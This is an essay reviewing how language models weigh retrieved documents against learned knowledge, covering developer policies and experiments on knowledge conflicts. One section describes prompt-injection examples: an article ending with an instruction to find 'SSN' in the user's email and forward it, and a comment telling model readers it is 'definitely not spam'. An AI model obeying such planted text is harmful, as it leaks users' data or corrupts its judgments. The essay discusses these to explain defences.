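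The same mistake can involve the model's own knowledge. A search may return a page that was also in the training data, and if training took proper account of it, the odds of 1 to 9 already include its evidence. Raising them to 3 to 9 would count the page twice. The error is easier to miss when the page agrees with the model, because they seem to confirm each other even if both got the claim from the same old leaflet. Assessing the two sources separately doesn't remove this problem, since both estimates can still rest on a shared origin. *ERA* (2026), for example, estimates the support from learned knowledge and from retrieved text independently, then measures their conflict with Dempster's rule, a formula for combining evidence from distinct sources.

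A model rarely has a record of which pages it saw in training, so it can't just discount the ones it has already learned from. Dates partly solve this problem. A regulator's announcement from after the model's training cutoff can't have influenced what it learned, although a new web page may still repeat an old source. A model with a search tool can also look for the document that several pages copied and count it once.

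Another difficulty is that the likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.02 are invented. If official leaflets wrongly gave 3 grams 20% of the time instead of 2%, the likelihood ratio would be 4.75 and the probability that 3 grams is correct would be only 35%. Readers who correct a verb have met thousands of similar slips, but few people know how often a leaflet of a certain age is wrong about a certain medicine. A forger can also copy the marks of an official leaflet, so the model needs the error rate of all pages that look official, which may be much higher than that of genuine leaflets.

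Models may find a document harder to judge than their own answers. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a rule based on the model's confidence in its remembered answer scored 66.9, while one based on its confidence in the document's answer scored only 53.2. Reliability estimates can also fail on unfamiliar material. Pham Van and Tran trained their system on facts from a database. When they tested it with Llama on ordinary passages, it gave answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% of them were right. Weighing sources by reliability depends on models having, or learning, better calibration than this.

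Supporters can reply that the decision often needs only a rough estimate. In the leaflet example, 3 grams remains the more likely answer as long as fewer than about one official leaflet in ten wrongly gives that figure. A fixed rule of always following the document also relies on a guess that the document's likelihood ratio is high enough every time, and nobody can correct that guess when better figures become available.

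Users, however, can't see how a model weighs its sources. Someone who reads "3 grams" can't tell whether the model's confidence was 51% or 99%. The advice about glue didn't show that it contradicted the model's own knowledge. Weighing can also make a system harder to audit, since a model might accept a sentence from one file and reject the same sentence from another. Pham Van and Tran reduce this problem by having the model output the document's claims, its own knowledge and how the two relate before answering. A patient who sees all three can tell that her leaflet is in dispute and ask a pharmacist.

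If she only wants to know which figure the leaflet gives, there is nothing to weigh.

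## The case for letting the request decide which source governs

When someone asks only what a leaflet says, a model that replies with what it believes instead gives a wrong answer, however good its reasons. For example, a hospital pharmacist who suspects misprints might ask a model to list the daily limit printed on each of 500 leaflets. One leaflet has 30 grams instead of 3. If the model enters 3 without mentioning the change, the pharmacist won't see the misprint in the list, even though 3 grams is the correct limit.

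People who would let the request decide think the right choice between a document and learned knowledge depends on what the person asked, which the other positions' rules overlook. Someone who wants a summary or a translation, or who asks about a contract, needs to know what the text says, while someone who wants advice needs to know what is true. Someone who wants a fact-check needs both answers and the difference between them.

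On this view, a model should understand the text accurately whatever the request, including what follows from it. A fact-checker who misreads 30 grams as 3 will miss the error. If a leaflet gives a limit of 3 grams and a patient asks whether it allows seven tablets of 500 milligrams, the answer is no, because seven tablets contain 3.5 grams, even if the model believes the true limit is 4. In Karimi and Richter's study, students were worse at recognizing such inferences when they disagreed with a text.

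Believing the text is a further step, which the model should take only if the task requires a belief about the world. A translator doesn't have to decide whether 3 grams is correct, but an adviser does. This position has no method of its own for making that decision, so the adviser has to weigh the sources by their reliability.

Reading the request helps a model more as the model gets better at spotting false documents. Suppose a document conflicts with the model's own answer in 100 cases, and the document is right in 60 and the model in the other 40. In half of each group, the user wants to know what the document says, and in the other half, what is true. A model that always gives the document's answer gets all 50 questions about the text right and 30 of the 50 about the world, for a total of 80. Reading the request wouldn't change its score, because it would give the document's answer either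 way. A perfect judge of truth that always gives the true answer also scores 80, because it gets all 50 questions about the world right but misreports the 20 false documents it was asked to report. If it also read the request, it would score 100.

Supporters of the other positions mostly accept this. The remaining dispute is whether developers should train one default for every request or teach the model to work out first what kind of answer the person wants. Developers could also rely on instructions to tell the model which source to follow, but when Ahmed and colleagues told models to follow the document, the models accepted outdated documents far more often.

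### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It puts documents, search results and tool output into one category, and Claude is meant to judge each by its source. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be skeptical of unreliable websites. When the question is what is true, this amounts to weighing sources by their reliability.

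The constitution also says Claude should look for what the person wants right now, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally," and for the goal behind it. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. The same approach suits a summary of a leaflet with a misprinted dose, where the model keeps the printed figure and tells the patient that it looks wrong.

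Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the standing instructions for that model in the company's own apps, as of September. Under one of them, the form of a request determines whose view the answer expresses. If a user asks Claude to argue for a position, Claude should give the best case its defenders would make, present it as theirs, and end with opposing views or disputes about the facts. The instruction concerns contested positions, but a model can faithfully summarize a doubtful document in the same way.

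Under another instruction, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after its knowledge cutoff that it can't verify without a search. When someone asks about a current office-holder, it should give its latest information, note that this may be outdated and suggest a web search. The rule guards against a model rejecting a true report because the event wasn't in its training data.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example in which a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article (OpenAI, 2025). The model should supply them, since readers don't expect satire to be true. In its advice to developers on writing prompts, OpenAI similarly says that a model should preserve the author's content and wording when editing. An editor who spots a false sentence can query it in the margin but shouldn't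 replace it unasked.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Going by published descriptions, the part called "Consider context carefully" is mainly about people's intentions rather than how far a model may trust a document. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says it explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, also mentions past chats and memories.

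*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the fullest account, is in German and reports that the rules extend to files and tool results. The model should weigh the usefulness of such material against the risk that it is stale, open to misreading or unsuitable for the audience. It shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and a preference it has inferred must never override an explicit instruction. If a user once mentioned her pregnancy, the model must not reveal it in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

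These accounts deal with facts only marginally. Stale information may be false, and in one example in the new Spec, an agent that pays bills automatically checks with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. None of their rules covers which figure a model should believe when a leaflet contradicts its training. The rules are still relevant to whether the request should decide which source governs, because a model has to judge a patient's intentions to decide whether she wants a summary or advice.

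That judgment can go wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. A model would make that mistake if a patient asked for a summary and it changed 30 to 3 because it concluded that she really needed a safe dose. It should give her the summary she asked for and point out the problem.

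Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach little about hard cases. Paying a bill to a changed account is an easy case, since a mistake could be expensive and asking takes little effort. A leaflet that differs by one gram from what a model learned in training is harder. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these texts describe, so the texts are evidence only of what the developers are aiming for.

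### Believing a document and obeying it

A document can contain instructions as well as claims, and a model needs separate reasons to believe the claims and to follow the instructions. A leaflet may be an excellent source on the daily limit and also include the line "Tell the reader to order from our website." The leaflet's accuracy doesn't give its manufacturer the right to direct the model, because that right comes from the people the model is working for.

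Both companies make this distinction. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions inside a document as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them and then act on the user's wishes. OpenAI similarly gives quoted text, attachments and tool outputs no authority by default. In one of its examples, a user pastes an article and asks for a summary. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches to a stranger. The model should write the summary, mention the odd instruction and send nothing.

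Users can delegate authority to a document. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI tells its models to ignore instructions unrelated to the task and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently. An instruction's trustworthiness depends partly on where the model found it. An instruction file in the project folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

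A model that refuses to obey documents can still be steered by them, because a false claim can have the same effect as a command. OpenAI gives the example of a model that sorts comments into spam and genuine. One comment advertises a cryptocurrency and adds, for any language model reading it, that it is "definitely not spam." That sentence contains no instruction, but a model that believed it would label the comment genuine. An invoice with a new account number can mislead a bill-paying agent in the same way. The agent already has the user's authority to pay the supplier, so the only thing in doubt is whether the number is correct. A model therefore needs separate tests for whether a sentence has any authority over it and whether the sentence is likely to be true.

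### When to report a disagreement

The patient who asks for a summary hasn't asked for the model's opinion of the leaflet, but she would still want to know about a misprint that could poison her. By default, OpenAI treats it as lying by omission when a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. An accurate summary that doesn't flag a dangerous dose would arguably break this rule. A user or developer can turn the default off with an explicit instruction, as an archive might if it wants summaries without comment.

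Whether the model should mention that it disagrees with a document depends on how likely the document is to be wrong, how much harm not knowing could do, and how much of the user's time the mention would take. A 1% chance that a medicine leaflet gives a dangerous dose justifies a sentence, but a 50% chance that it gives the wrong founding year for the manufacturer usually doesn't, unless the user is writing the company's history. The model can also stay silent when the user already knows about the problem, for example when she asks for a summary of "this outdated leaflet."

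The note should tell the patient where each figure comes from and how to resolve the difference, as in "The leaflet gives a limit of 3 grams a day. Most references I learned from give 4, so you may want to check the leaflet's date or ask a pharmacist." Writing "The limit is 3 to 4 grams" would give a range that neither source supports. A general warning that leaflets can contain errors probably wouldn't help much either, since such warnings mostly failed with human readers.

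### Six cases

The table compares the positions on six requests. To make the differences clear, it treats the first three positions as rules that apply regardless of what the user asked, which is stricter than most of their supporters intend.

| Request | Follow the document | Keep well-founded knowledge | Weigh by reliability | Let the request decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a leaflet that gives 3 grams, when the model learned 4 | 3 grams | 4 grams | Whichever is more likely | 3 grams, with a note if a reader may act on it |
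| Advise a patient who has that leaflet | 3 grams | 4 grams | Depends on the leaflet and the harm of an error | The same weighing |
| Name the football world champions from a report later than the cutoff | Spain | Argentina, unless the model treats the title as changeable | Spain, if the newspaper is credible | Spain, attributed to the report |
| Say who wins at Waterloo in a novel where Napoleon does | Napoleon | Wellington and his allies | Wellington and his allies | Napoleon |
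| State the notice period in a lease that requires 300 days | 300 days | 300 days, as training holds nothing about this lease | Possibly 30, if 300 looks like a slip | 300 days, with a note that this is unusual |
| Fix a program after Python reports that `append` doesn't exist | Stop using `append` | May go on using `append` | Stop using `append` | Stop using `append`, and ignore unrelated commands in the output |

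When a model summarizes a leaflet, the only correct figure is the one on the page, so weighing it against the model's own answer introduces errors. Whether the model should add a note that its own answer differs depends on the reader. A patient should get one, but a librarian cataloguing old leaflets has no use for it.

**Advising from it.** The request establishes only that the question is about the medicine. The model still has to weigh the leaflet against what it learned. If the leaflet is official, the earlier odds calculation favors 3 grams. A model that always follows the document would also answer 3 grams, but for a worse reason, and it would recommend 30 grams to a patient with the misprinted leaflet.

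Spain won the title shortly after the cutoff that Anthropic gives for Fable 5.1. If a user pastes in a newspaper report of the final and the model has no search tool, "neither confirms nor denies" permits an answer such as "According to this report, Spain are the champions, but I can't check that." If the report comes from a major newspaper, this is more cautious than the evidence warrants, because a model that weighed the sources would think it very likely that Spain won. The caution does the user little harm, since she still gets the name. A hedged answer works less well when she wants a photo caption with one name in it, because the model has to choose, and Spain is clearly the better choice.

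A reader discussing a novel in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo wants the novel's answer when she asks who won the battle. The model still needs its own knowledge, because everything the novelist hasn't changed carries over from the real world. If she asks who rules France in the novel in 1820, the model has to combine Napoleon's invented victory with facts the novelist never states, such as that Paris is still the capital. If she then asks "Did that really happen?", she is asking about real history, and the answer changes. Until she asks, a note after every invention would only ruin the conversation.

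Most leases ask for something like 30 days' notice, so a lease that requires 300 may contain a typing error. If a tenant asks how much notice her lease requires, a model could reasonably guess that the landlord meant 30, but answering with that guess is dangerous. If she gives 30 days' notice and the landlord insists on the text, she could owe months of rent. The model should report 300, mention that this is unusual and possibly a slip, and suggest asking the landlord to confirm the period in writing. If she asks whether a court would enforce the clause, the lease can't settle that, and what the model learned about housing law becomes relevant.

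**The tool's output.** Python is the sort of established tool that Askell and colleagues want Claude to trust, so the model should accept its error message here. But a tool's output can be correct without answering the user's question. Suppose the model searches a folder for invoices and the tool reports that there are none, although the user has mentioned hundreds. The tool may be working correctly, and the model may have searched the wrong folder because it mistyped the name. It should check the name before telling the user that her invoices are gone.

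### Ambiguous requests

The position depends on the model reading the request correctly, and people often don't say which kind of answer they want. A patient who pastes in a leaflet and types "What's the limit?" may be asking about the leaflet, the medicine or both, without having noticed that these could differ. Some users paste in a document with no instruction.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless, since both readings lead to the same answer whenever the document agrees with what the model has learned. If a fifth of requests are ambiguous and one document in twenty contradicts the model on the point at issue, only about one request in a hundred has both problems, assuming the two are unrelated. Even then, the model can often answer both readings by giving the leaflet's figure, attributing it and adding that other sources differ. Mowshowitz reads the new Model Spec as favoring this approach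 to ambiguous questions. Under the 2025 version, the model was supposed to give a robust answer or a safe guess with its assumptions stated, and to ask a clarifying question where appropriate. Anthropic wants Claude to try to address an ambiguous query before asking what the person meant.

Some settings leave no room for this, such as a program that copies limits into a spreadsheet, which needs one number per leaflet and may have no person to ask. The developer has to decide in advance whether the column holds printed limits or recommended ones, and can add a second column for the model to flag doubtful figures. If the developer forgets to decide, the printed figure is the safer default for a column headed "limit on leaflet," because a pharmacist can check it against the page.

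A harder problem is that even when a request is clear, the reader can mistake a report of what a document says for confirmation that it is true. She asks what the leaflet says, reads "3 grams" and a week later remembers only that the limit is 3 grams. People absorbed false facts from stories they knew were fiction, so even if a model keeps what a document says separate from what it believes, it can't ensure that its readers will. Attributing the claim in the same sentence ("the leaflet gives 3 grams") helps a little. For dangerous errors, the model has to add a warning even when the user asked only for a report.

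### Readers who stop reading the warnings

People stop paying attention to warnings when they see too many. OpenAI says that agents that ask for permission too often could lead users to confirm everything automatically. A pharmacist who finds a caveat under every summary is likely to start ignoring the caveats too.

The problem gets worse when serious errors are rare. Suppose a model summarizes 1,000 documents, 20 of which contain a serious mistake. A sensitive model that catches 18 of them but also flags 10% of the sound documents produces 116 warnings, of which 98 are false alarms. Its readers will learn that about five in six warnings are groundless. A stricter model that catches only 12 and flags 1% of the sound documents produces about 22 warnings, more than half of them justified, but it misses eight serious mistakes instead of two. These numbers are invented, but any developer who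 sets a threshold for warnings has to choose between more false alarms and more missed mistakes.

The threshold for mentioning a doubt can depend on the harm an error would cause. A model might mention even a slight doubt about a dose but leave out most doubts about dates. It can also keep each warning short, since Anthropic asks for brief caveats, with most of the response on the main answer. In the pharmacist's list of 500 leaflets, a mark beside the unusual entries would be enough. She could then look at the leaflet that prints 30 grams without reading a paragraph about the other 499.

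## Do current models defer too much or too little?

Before changing how much a model trusts documents, a developer needs to know whether it currently trusts them too much or too little. Researchers have given opposite answers. In 2021, researchers mainly worried that models ignored what they read. By 2023, another group had found that models accepted almost any well-written passage. By then, both the models and the passages used to test them had changed.

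### Swapped names and fluent forgeries

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions with passages that answered them and replaced the answer with another name of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When they asked whom the country had fought, the model still answered "Germany". They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and they measured its stubbornness with a memorization ratio:

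memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

The researchers tested versions of T5, an early Google language model, that they had trained further on sets of questions and answers. One version, trained on general questions, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and another, trained on questions about news articles, gave it up to 75% of the time. The general version rarely gave the substituted name in more than half of its answers, and the news version did so even less often. Many of the remaining answers matched neither name.

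This reliance on memory mostly occurred with answers that the models had been trained to give. In one test of the general version, the ratio was 27% to 30% when the answer had appeared in its training set, but only 1.5% on similar questions with new answers. Training had also partly taught the models to ignore passages, because the search results paired with the training questions didn't always contain the answer. When Longpre and colleagues trained a model on passages that always contained the answer, it relied on memory much less.

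Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were also part of the cause. They had eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, answer questions from memory, then showed them passages that contradicted their answers. Some passages had a swapped name, which could produce a sentence that called London the capital of the USA and then mentioned the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." after reading that one. ChatGPT wrote the other passages from scratch to support a different answer. One described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cited a royal palace and a government website as evidence.

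The same models often kept their own answers when a passage had a swapped name, but usually gave up those answers when the passage was fluent. When two fluent passages contradicted their answers, ChatGPT kept its answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 did so 8.9% of the time. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. The quality of the passage therefore accounts for much of the disagreement between the two studies.

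A swapped name is also a poor test of whether a model defers too little, since a careful reader would doubt such a passage too. If everything else in a text points to Washington, "London" looks like a mistake. Similarly, when Longpre and colleagues replaced numbers and dates with the names of people or places, making the passages nonsensical, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training set.

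Xie and colleagues also gave the models one passage supporting their answer and one against it. GPT-4 kept its answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT 43%. With two passages on each side, the figures rose to 75% and 63%. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but a model with good reason for a belief should keep it when the passages for and against it are equally strong. The effect of order is harder to defend. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second, although the order was no indication of which passage was true.

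### What happens with real documents

Both studies used text made for the experiment. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) instead took questions that models had answered wrongly from memory and added a real passage containing the right answer. Across six sets of questions, three models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. On average, Llama 2 7B switched to the right answer 77% of the time, gave a new wrong answer 21% of the time and kept its old answer 1.6% of the time. It therefore misread the passage about 13 times as often as it stuck to its old answer.

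Models were more likely to keep a wrong answer when the passage also mentioned it. One passage reported that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, but a model that had named Beyoncé from memory named her again. When Llama 2 kept its wrong answer, the passage contained that answer 32% to 88% of the time, depending on the set of questions, compared with 5% to 28% overall. To test whether the answer's presence was the cause, Kortukov and colleagues added the wrong answer after each passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On one set of questions, Llama 2 then kept its wrong answer 12.5% of the time, up from 1.4%.

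In this experiment, merely naming the old answer made a model more likely to repeat it. This could matter for documents that explain a change. A leaflet that says "the limit is now 3 grams, reduced from 4" gives the reader a reason to accept the new figure, but it also contains the figure the model learned. An explicit correction might work better, since the words added in the experiment didn't say that the old answer was wrong. Refutation texts help people by naming the old belief and rejecting it.

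Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to ignore retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem. Their results support this for true documents, but every passage they tested was correct, so a model that copied whatever it read would have done very well. The results therefore can't show whether models believe documents too readily.

For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues took 1,329 claims from fact-checking websites and collected 5,490 passages about them, mostly through search engines. People then judged whether each passage supported or refuted its claim. About half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear side or contained too little information to decide, and most artificial tests leave such passages out.

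Researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B judge claims with and without a passage about each one. They scored how far each passage moved a model's probabilities toward the passage's verdict, from −1 to 1, with negative scores meaning the model moved away from it. Scores were often negative when artificial passages refuted a claim, but rarely with real passages. Real supporting passages also moved the models less than artificial ones did, so the artificial tests exaggerated both resistance and compliance.

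Conflicts were less common with real passages too. Llama's own verdict contradicted 58% of the real passages that supported a claim, compared with 97% in one artificial set. The rate is probably lower still in ordinary searches, because fact-checkers choose disputed claims. These results come from only two small, older models.

Which facts a model gives up may matter more than how often it defers. Augenstein, who worked on the fact-checking study, describes an experiment in which the same group compared facts that never change with facts that change over time or depend on a point of view. Models gave up the fixed facts more easily than the others, nearly the opposite of what a sensible reader would do. A model with this pattern defers too much on fixed facts and too little on the others, and its average rate of deference would hide both errors.

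### Five models and one false sentence

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested larger and more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. The questions were in three equal groups, based on how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a little-known film by Gus Trikonis.

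In the simplest version, the false sentence came just before the question, with no instructions. In another, the model answered first, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence. A third version, used for 100 of the questions, added a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge instead.

| Model | Correct with no document | Followed the false sentence | Followed it after giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
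|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When given only the false sentence, Claude repeated the sentence's answer for 446 of the 450 questions. It had answered 234 of them correctly without the sentence, so in at least 230 cases one unsupported claim was enough to replace a correct answer. Familiarity made almost no difference, since Claude followed the sentence for 98.7% of the best-known subjects. Only Llama followed it noticeably less often on those subjects, at 72%.

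Once Claude had given its own answer, it followed the false sentence for 95% of the least-known subjects but only 72% of the best-known. GPT-5.5 behaved almost identically. This pattern is more sensible, because a model's answers about well-known subjects are more likely to be right. The pattern appeared only when the model had given its answer in an earlier turn of the conversation. When the user's message just restated GPT-5.5's answer, the model still followed the false sentence 98% of the time.

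The instruction had the largest effect. When told to answer only from the document, all five models gave the document's answer whenever they gave either of the two. When they were told to use their own knowledge, Claude's figure fell to 7.6%. So Claude could ignore the document, but by default it didn't. DeepSeek was much less able to ignore it.

The 7.6% leaves out replies that gave neither the false answer nor the model's earlier one. The breakdown by familiarity implies that Claude gave the false answer to 5 of the 100 questions, its earlier answer to 61, and some other answer to 34. Some of those 34 may have been correct, because the scoring program matched only words of at least six letters and could miss short surnames.

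Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so accepting a correction was often reasonable, and the 99.1% should not be read as a rate of credulity. Someone who gets half of such questions wrong would normally believe a user who names a film's director, since few people make up a director and then ask who it was. This defense is weaker for the 234 questions that Claude had answered correctly, although Claude might not have known which of its answers were right.

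The prompt also left unclear whether the user wanted the truth or the answer given in the text. A sentence followed by a question about it looks like a reading exercise, in which "David Nutter" is the correct answer. If the request should decide which answer is right, nobody can mark the reply right or wrong without knowing what the user wanted. The experiment therefore shows what these models do by default, but only partly shows whether that default is a mistake.

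The paper's discussion overstates the danger at one point. It says GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 94.6% of well-known facts, even after giving its own answer. In the paper's results, that figure is for the least-known subjects, and the figure for the best-known is 71.0%.

A bare sentence about a film also differs from most documents that people give a model. When Ahmed and colleagues gave two other models outdated official guidance, the models abandoned only about a third of their correct answers. The models and subjects were different, so the gap has several possible causes, but it is a reason not to expect 99% everywhere. Newer versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini have also come out since.

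Jeripity Venkata uses the results to explain why earlier studies disagreed. When a model sees only a document, its response depends mainly on how convincing the document is. When the conversation also includes the model's own answer, its response depends more on how well it knows the fact. An explicit instruction can outweigh both factors. The experiment directly supports the last two claims, but the first rests on the earlier studies because the experiment's false sentences were all equally plain.

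### One model that makes both errors

Sun, Bai and Dredze kept the facts constant while changing the task, and also varied how believable the contradictions were. If a model believes that boulders carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, one passage might say that Mars's gravity caused them and another that an alien dance party did. The plausible contradictions came from existing collections of conflicting answers, and GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones. In most tasks the models chose among four answers, but in one they only had to copy the sentence that answered the question.

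Contradictions made little difference when models had to copy a sentence, but did much more harm when models had to paraphrase or draw inferences from the passage to answer. On these document-only questions, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages it agreed with. Sun and colleagues call this the largest gap among their six models, but in their detailed results Qwen2.5-14B fell further, from 87.4% to 41.6%. Mistral-7B was an exception in a separate test of how the instructions were worded, where it did better on contradicting passages.

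The opposite error appeared when the task was to ignore the passage and answer from learned knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its learned knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contained an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The last score isn't far above the 25% it would get by guessing.

GPT-5.2 therefore deferred too little when it should have reported what the passage said, and too much when it should have answered from its own beliefs. Both errors depended on how believable the passage was, even though the instructions had made that irrelevant. Training the model to always defer more, or always defer less, would probably reduce one error and increase the other.

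These results look worse than those of GPT-5.5, which always followed the false sentence under one instruction and rarely did under the other. Some of the difference may come from progress between versions, but the tasks also differed. Picking a director's name out of a sentence that repeats the question is close to copying, and Sun and colleagues found that contradictions barely affected copying. A full passage is also harder to dismiss than a bare assertion, especially without a warning that it may contain errors. Measuring the improvement would require running the same model on both tests.

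Repetition also influenced the models. The researchers took a plausible passage that contradicted what the models believed and repeated it until it was as long as a version with an added explanation. The models answered from the repeated passage about as well as from the explained one. But when they had to report both the passage's answer and their own, more of their mistakes were giving only the repeated answer. A search that returns several copies of one page could have a similar effect.

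The same problem affects models that researchers use to grade other models. When they grade an answer against a reference answer, they should set aside their own opinion. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and two people grade 50 answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each person.

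In one disagreement, the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The answer under review also said yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to sand down the tooth and apply motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, even though the grading rules allowed false details if the main answer was right. A patient would want that objection, but it makes the score misleading for a researcher measuring faithfulness.

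Fifty examples are too few to show how common this is. The researchers suggest that the problem may be worse in GPT-5.2, but they infer this from the model's other results and did not test it as a judge. If the bias is widespread, tests that rely on model judges, such as FACTS Grounding, could mark models down for accurately reporting false documents and make them look less faithful than they are.

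### How the failures compare with those of human readers

People and models can both repeat a text accurately and still have trouble using it. The Iranian students recognized paraphrases of arguments they disagreed with, but they were worse at recognizing what followed from them. The models copied sentences that contradicted what they believed with little trouble, but did worse when they had to work out an answer. Testing only whether they can quote the text would miss this problem. For example, a model might copy the leaflet's figure correctly into a summary and still get the number of tablets it allows wrong.

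Knowing a fact gives both people and models only limited protection. People picked up errors from stories even about facts they had known two weeks earlier, and most of the five models followed the false sentence almost as often for famous subjects as for obscure ones. The effect was much larger for Claude than for people, though. In one experiment, a false claim in a story roughly doubled readers' error rate, to 29%, while a false sentence displaced nearly all of Claude's correct answers. But the readers, unlike Claude, no longer had the text in front of them.

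People and models are both better at resisting falsehoods that are far from the truth than believable ones. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people don't notice that it should be Noah, but they do notice if the name is Nixon. Similarly, GPT-5.2 stuck to its own knowledge much better when a passage was implausible than when it was plausible.

Recalling a belief made both the sixth-graders and Claude rely on it more. The sixth-graders who recalled their ideas about sunlight before reading let those ideas override the text, which hurt them because the text was correct. Giving its own answer first helped Claude, which then followed the false sentence less often. A developer who has a model recall its own answer before it reads a document should expect it to follow fewer false claims, but also fewer true ones.

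Human readers and models seem to differ most clearly in how they respond to instructions. General warnings about errors did little to help people reading stories, but a short instruction cut how often Claude followed the sentence from 100% to 7.6%. However, the instruction told Claude which source to use, while the warnings left readers to find the errors themselves. A fair comparison would give models only the warning.

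People also let their beliefs interfere when only logic matters, which psychologists call belief bias. Psychologists often test for it with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. From "all students read" and "some people who read write essays", many people conclude that some students write essays. This sounds right but isn't valid, because the people who write essays might not be students. People spot the same error more easily when the conclusion is harder to believe, such as "some students are professors".

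In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found that language models show this bias too. They wrote new syllogisms and gave them to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5. Both people and models were more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, and they tended to find the same problems difficult. With simple inferences, such as comparing the sizes of puddles and seas, beliefs didn't clearly affect either group's accuracy.

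Later models still show the bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports it in most of the models tested. But these models were better at judging whether an argument was valid than whether its conclusion was believable, the reverse of the usual human pattern. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), a set of Japanese syllogisms with conclusions that contradict common beliefs, suggests that one cause may be training models on people's preferences, since people may prefer reasoning that agrees with their beliefs.

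The bias was also the subject of a 2026 research competition, for which the organizers supplied 960 syllogisms. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry that added formal verification to a language model, valid and invalid arguments were balanced across believable and unbelievable content. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes how the organizers scored the entries. They averaged two gaps in accuracy, one between valid and invalid arguments and the other between plausible and implausible ones. They called the result the content effect and used it to reduce each entry's accuracy:

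score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

An entry that reasons equally well about every kind of content keeps its full accuracy.

Belief bias is a form of override, because the model is asked only what follows from the text but lets its own beliefs affect the answer. For example, if a leaflet reaches a true conclusion that its premises don't support, a biased model will approve the argument, and a user who checks only the conclusion won't notice the error.

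Models and people may make similar mistakes for different reasons, so a remedy that works for people, such as marking errors with a pencil, is worth testing on models but can't be assumed to work.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Whether models defer too much overall depends on how often documents are wrong when they contradict a model. Suppose a model keeps 5% of its wrong answers when a true document corrects them and gives up 95% of its right answers when a false document contradicts them. In 1,000 conflicts where exactly one side is right, the two errors are equally common if 50 of the documents are false. If 100 are false, the model makes 95 errors by deferring too much and 45 by deferring too little.

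Most of its errors would then come from deferring too much, yet telling it to defer less could lead to more errors. A model that always kept its own answer would be wrong in 900 of those 1,000 conflicts. Judging whether models defer too much therefore requires knowing the real share of false documents, but most of the experiments above fixed that share in advance. Kortukov and colleagues used only true documents, and Jeripity Venkata used only false sentences.

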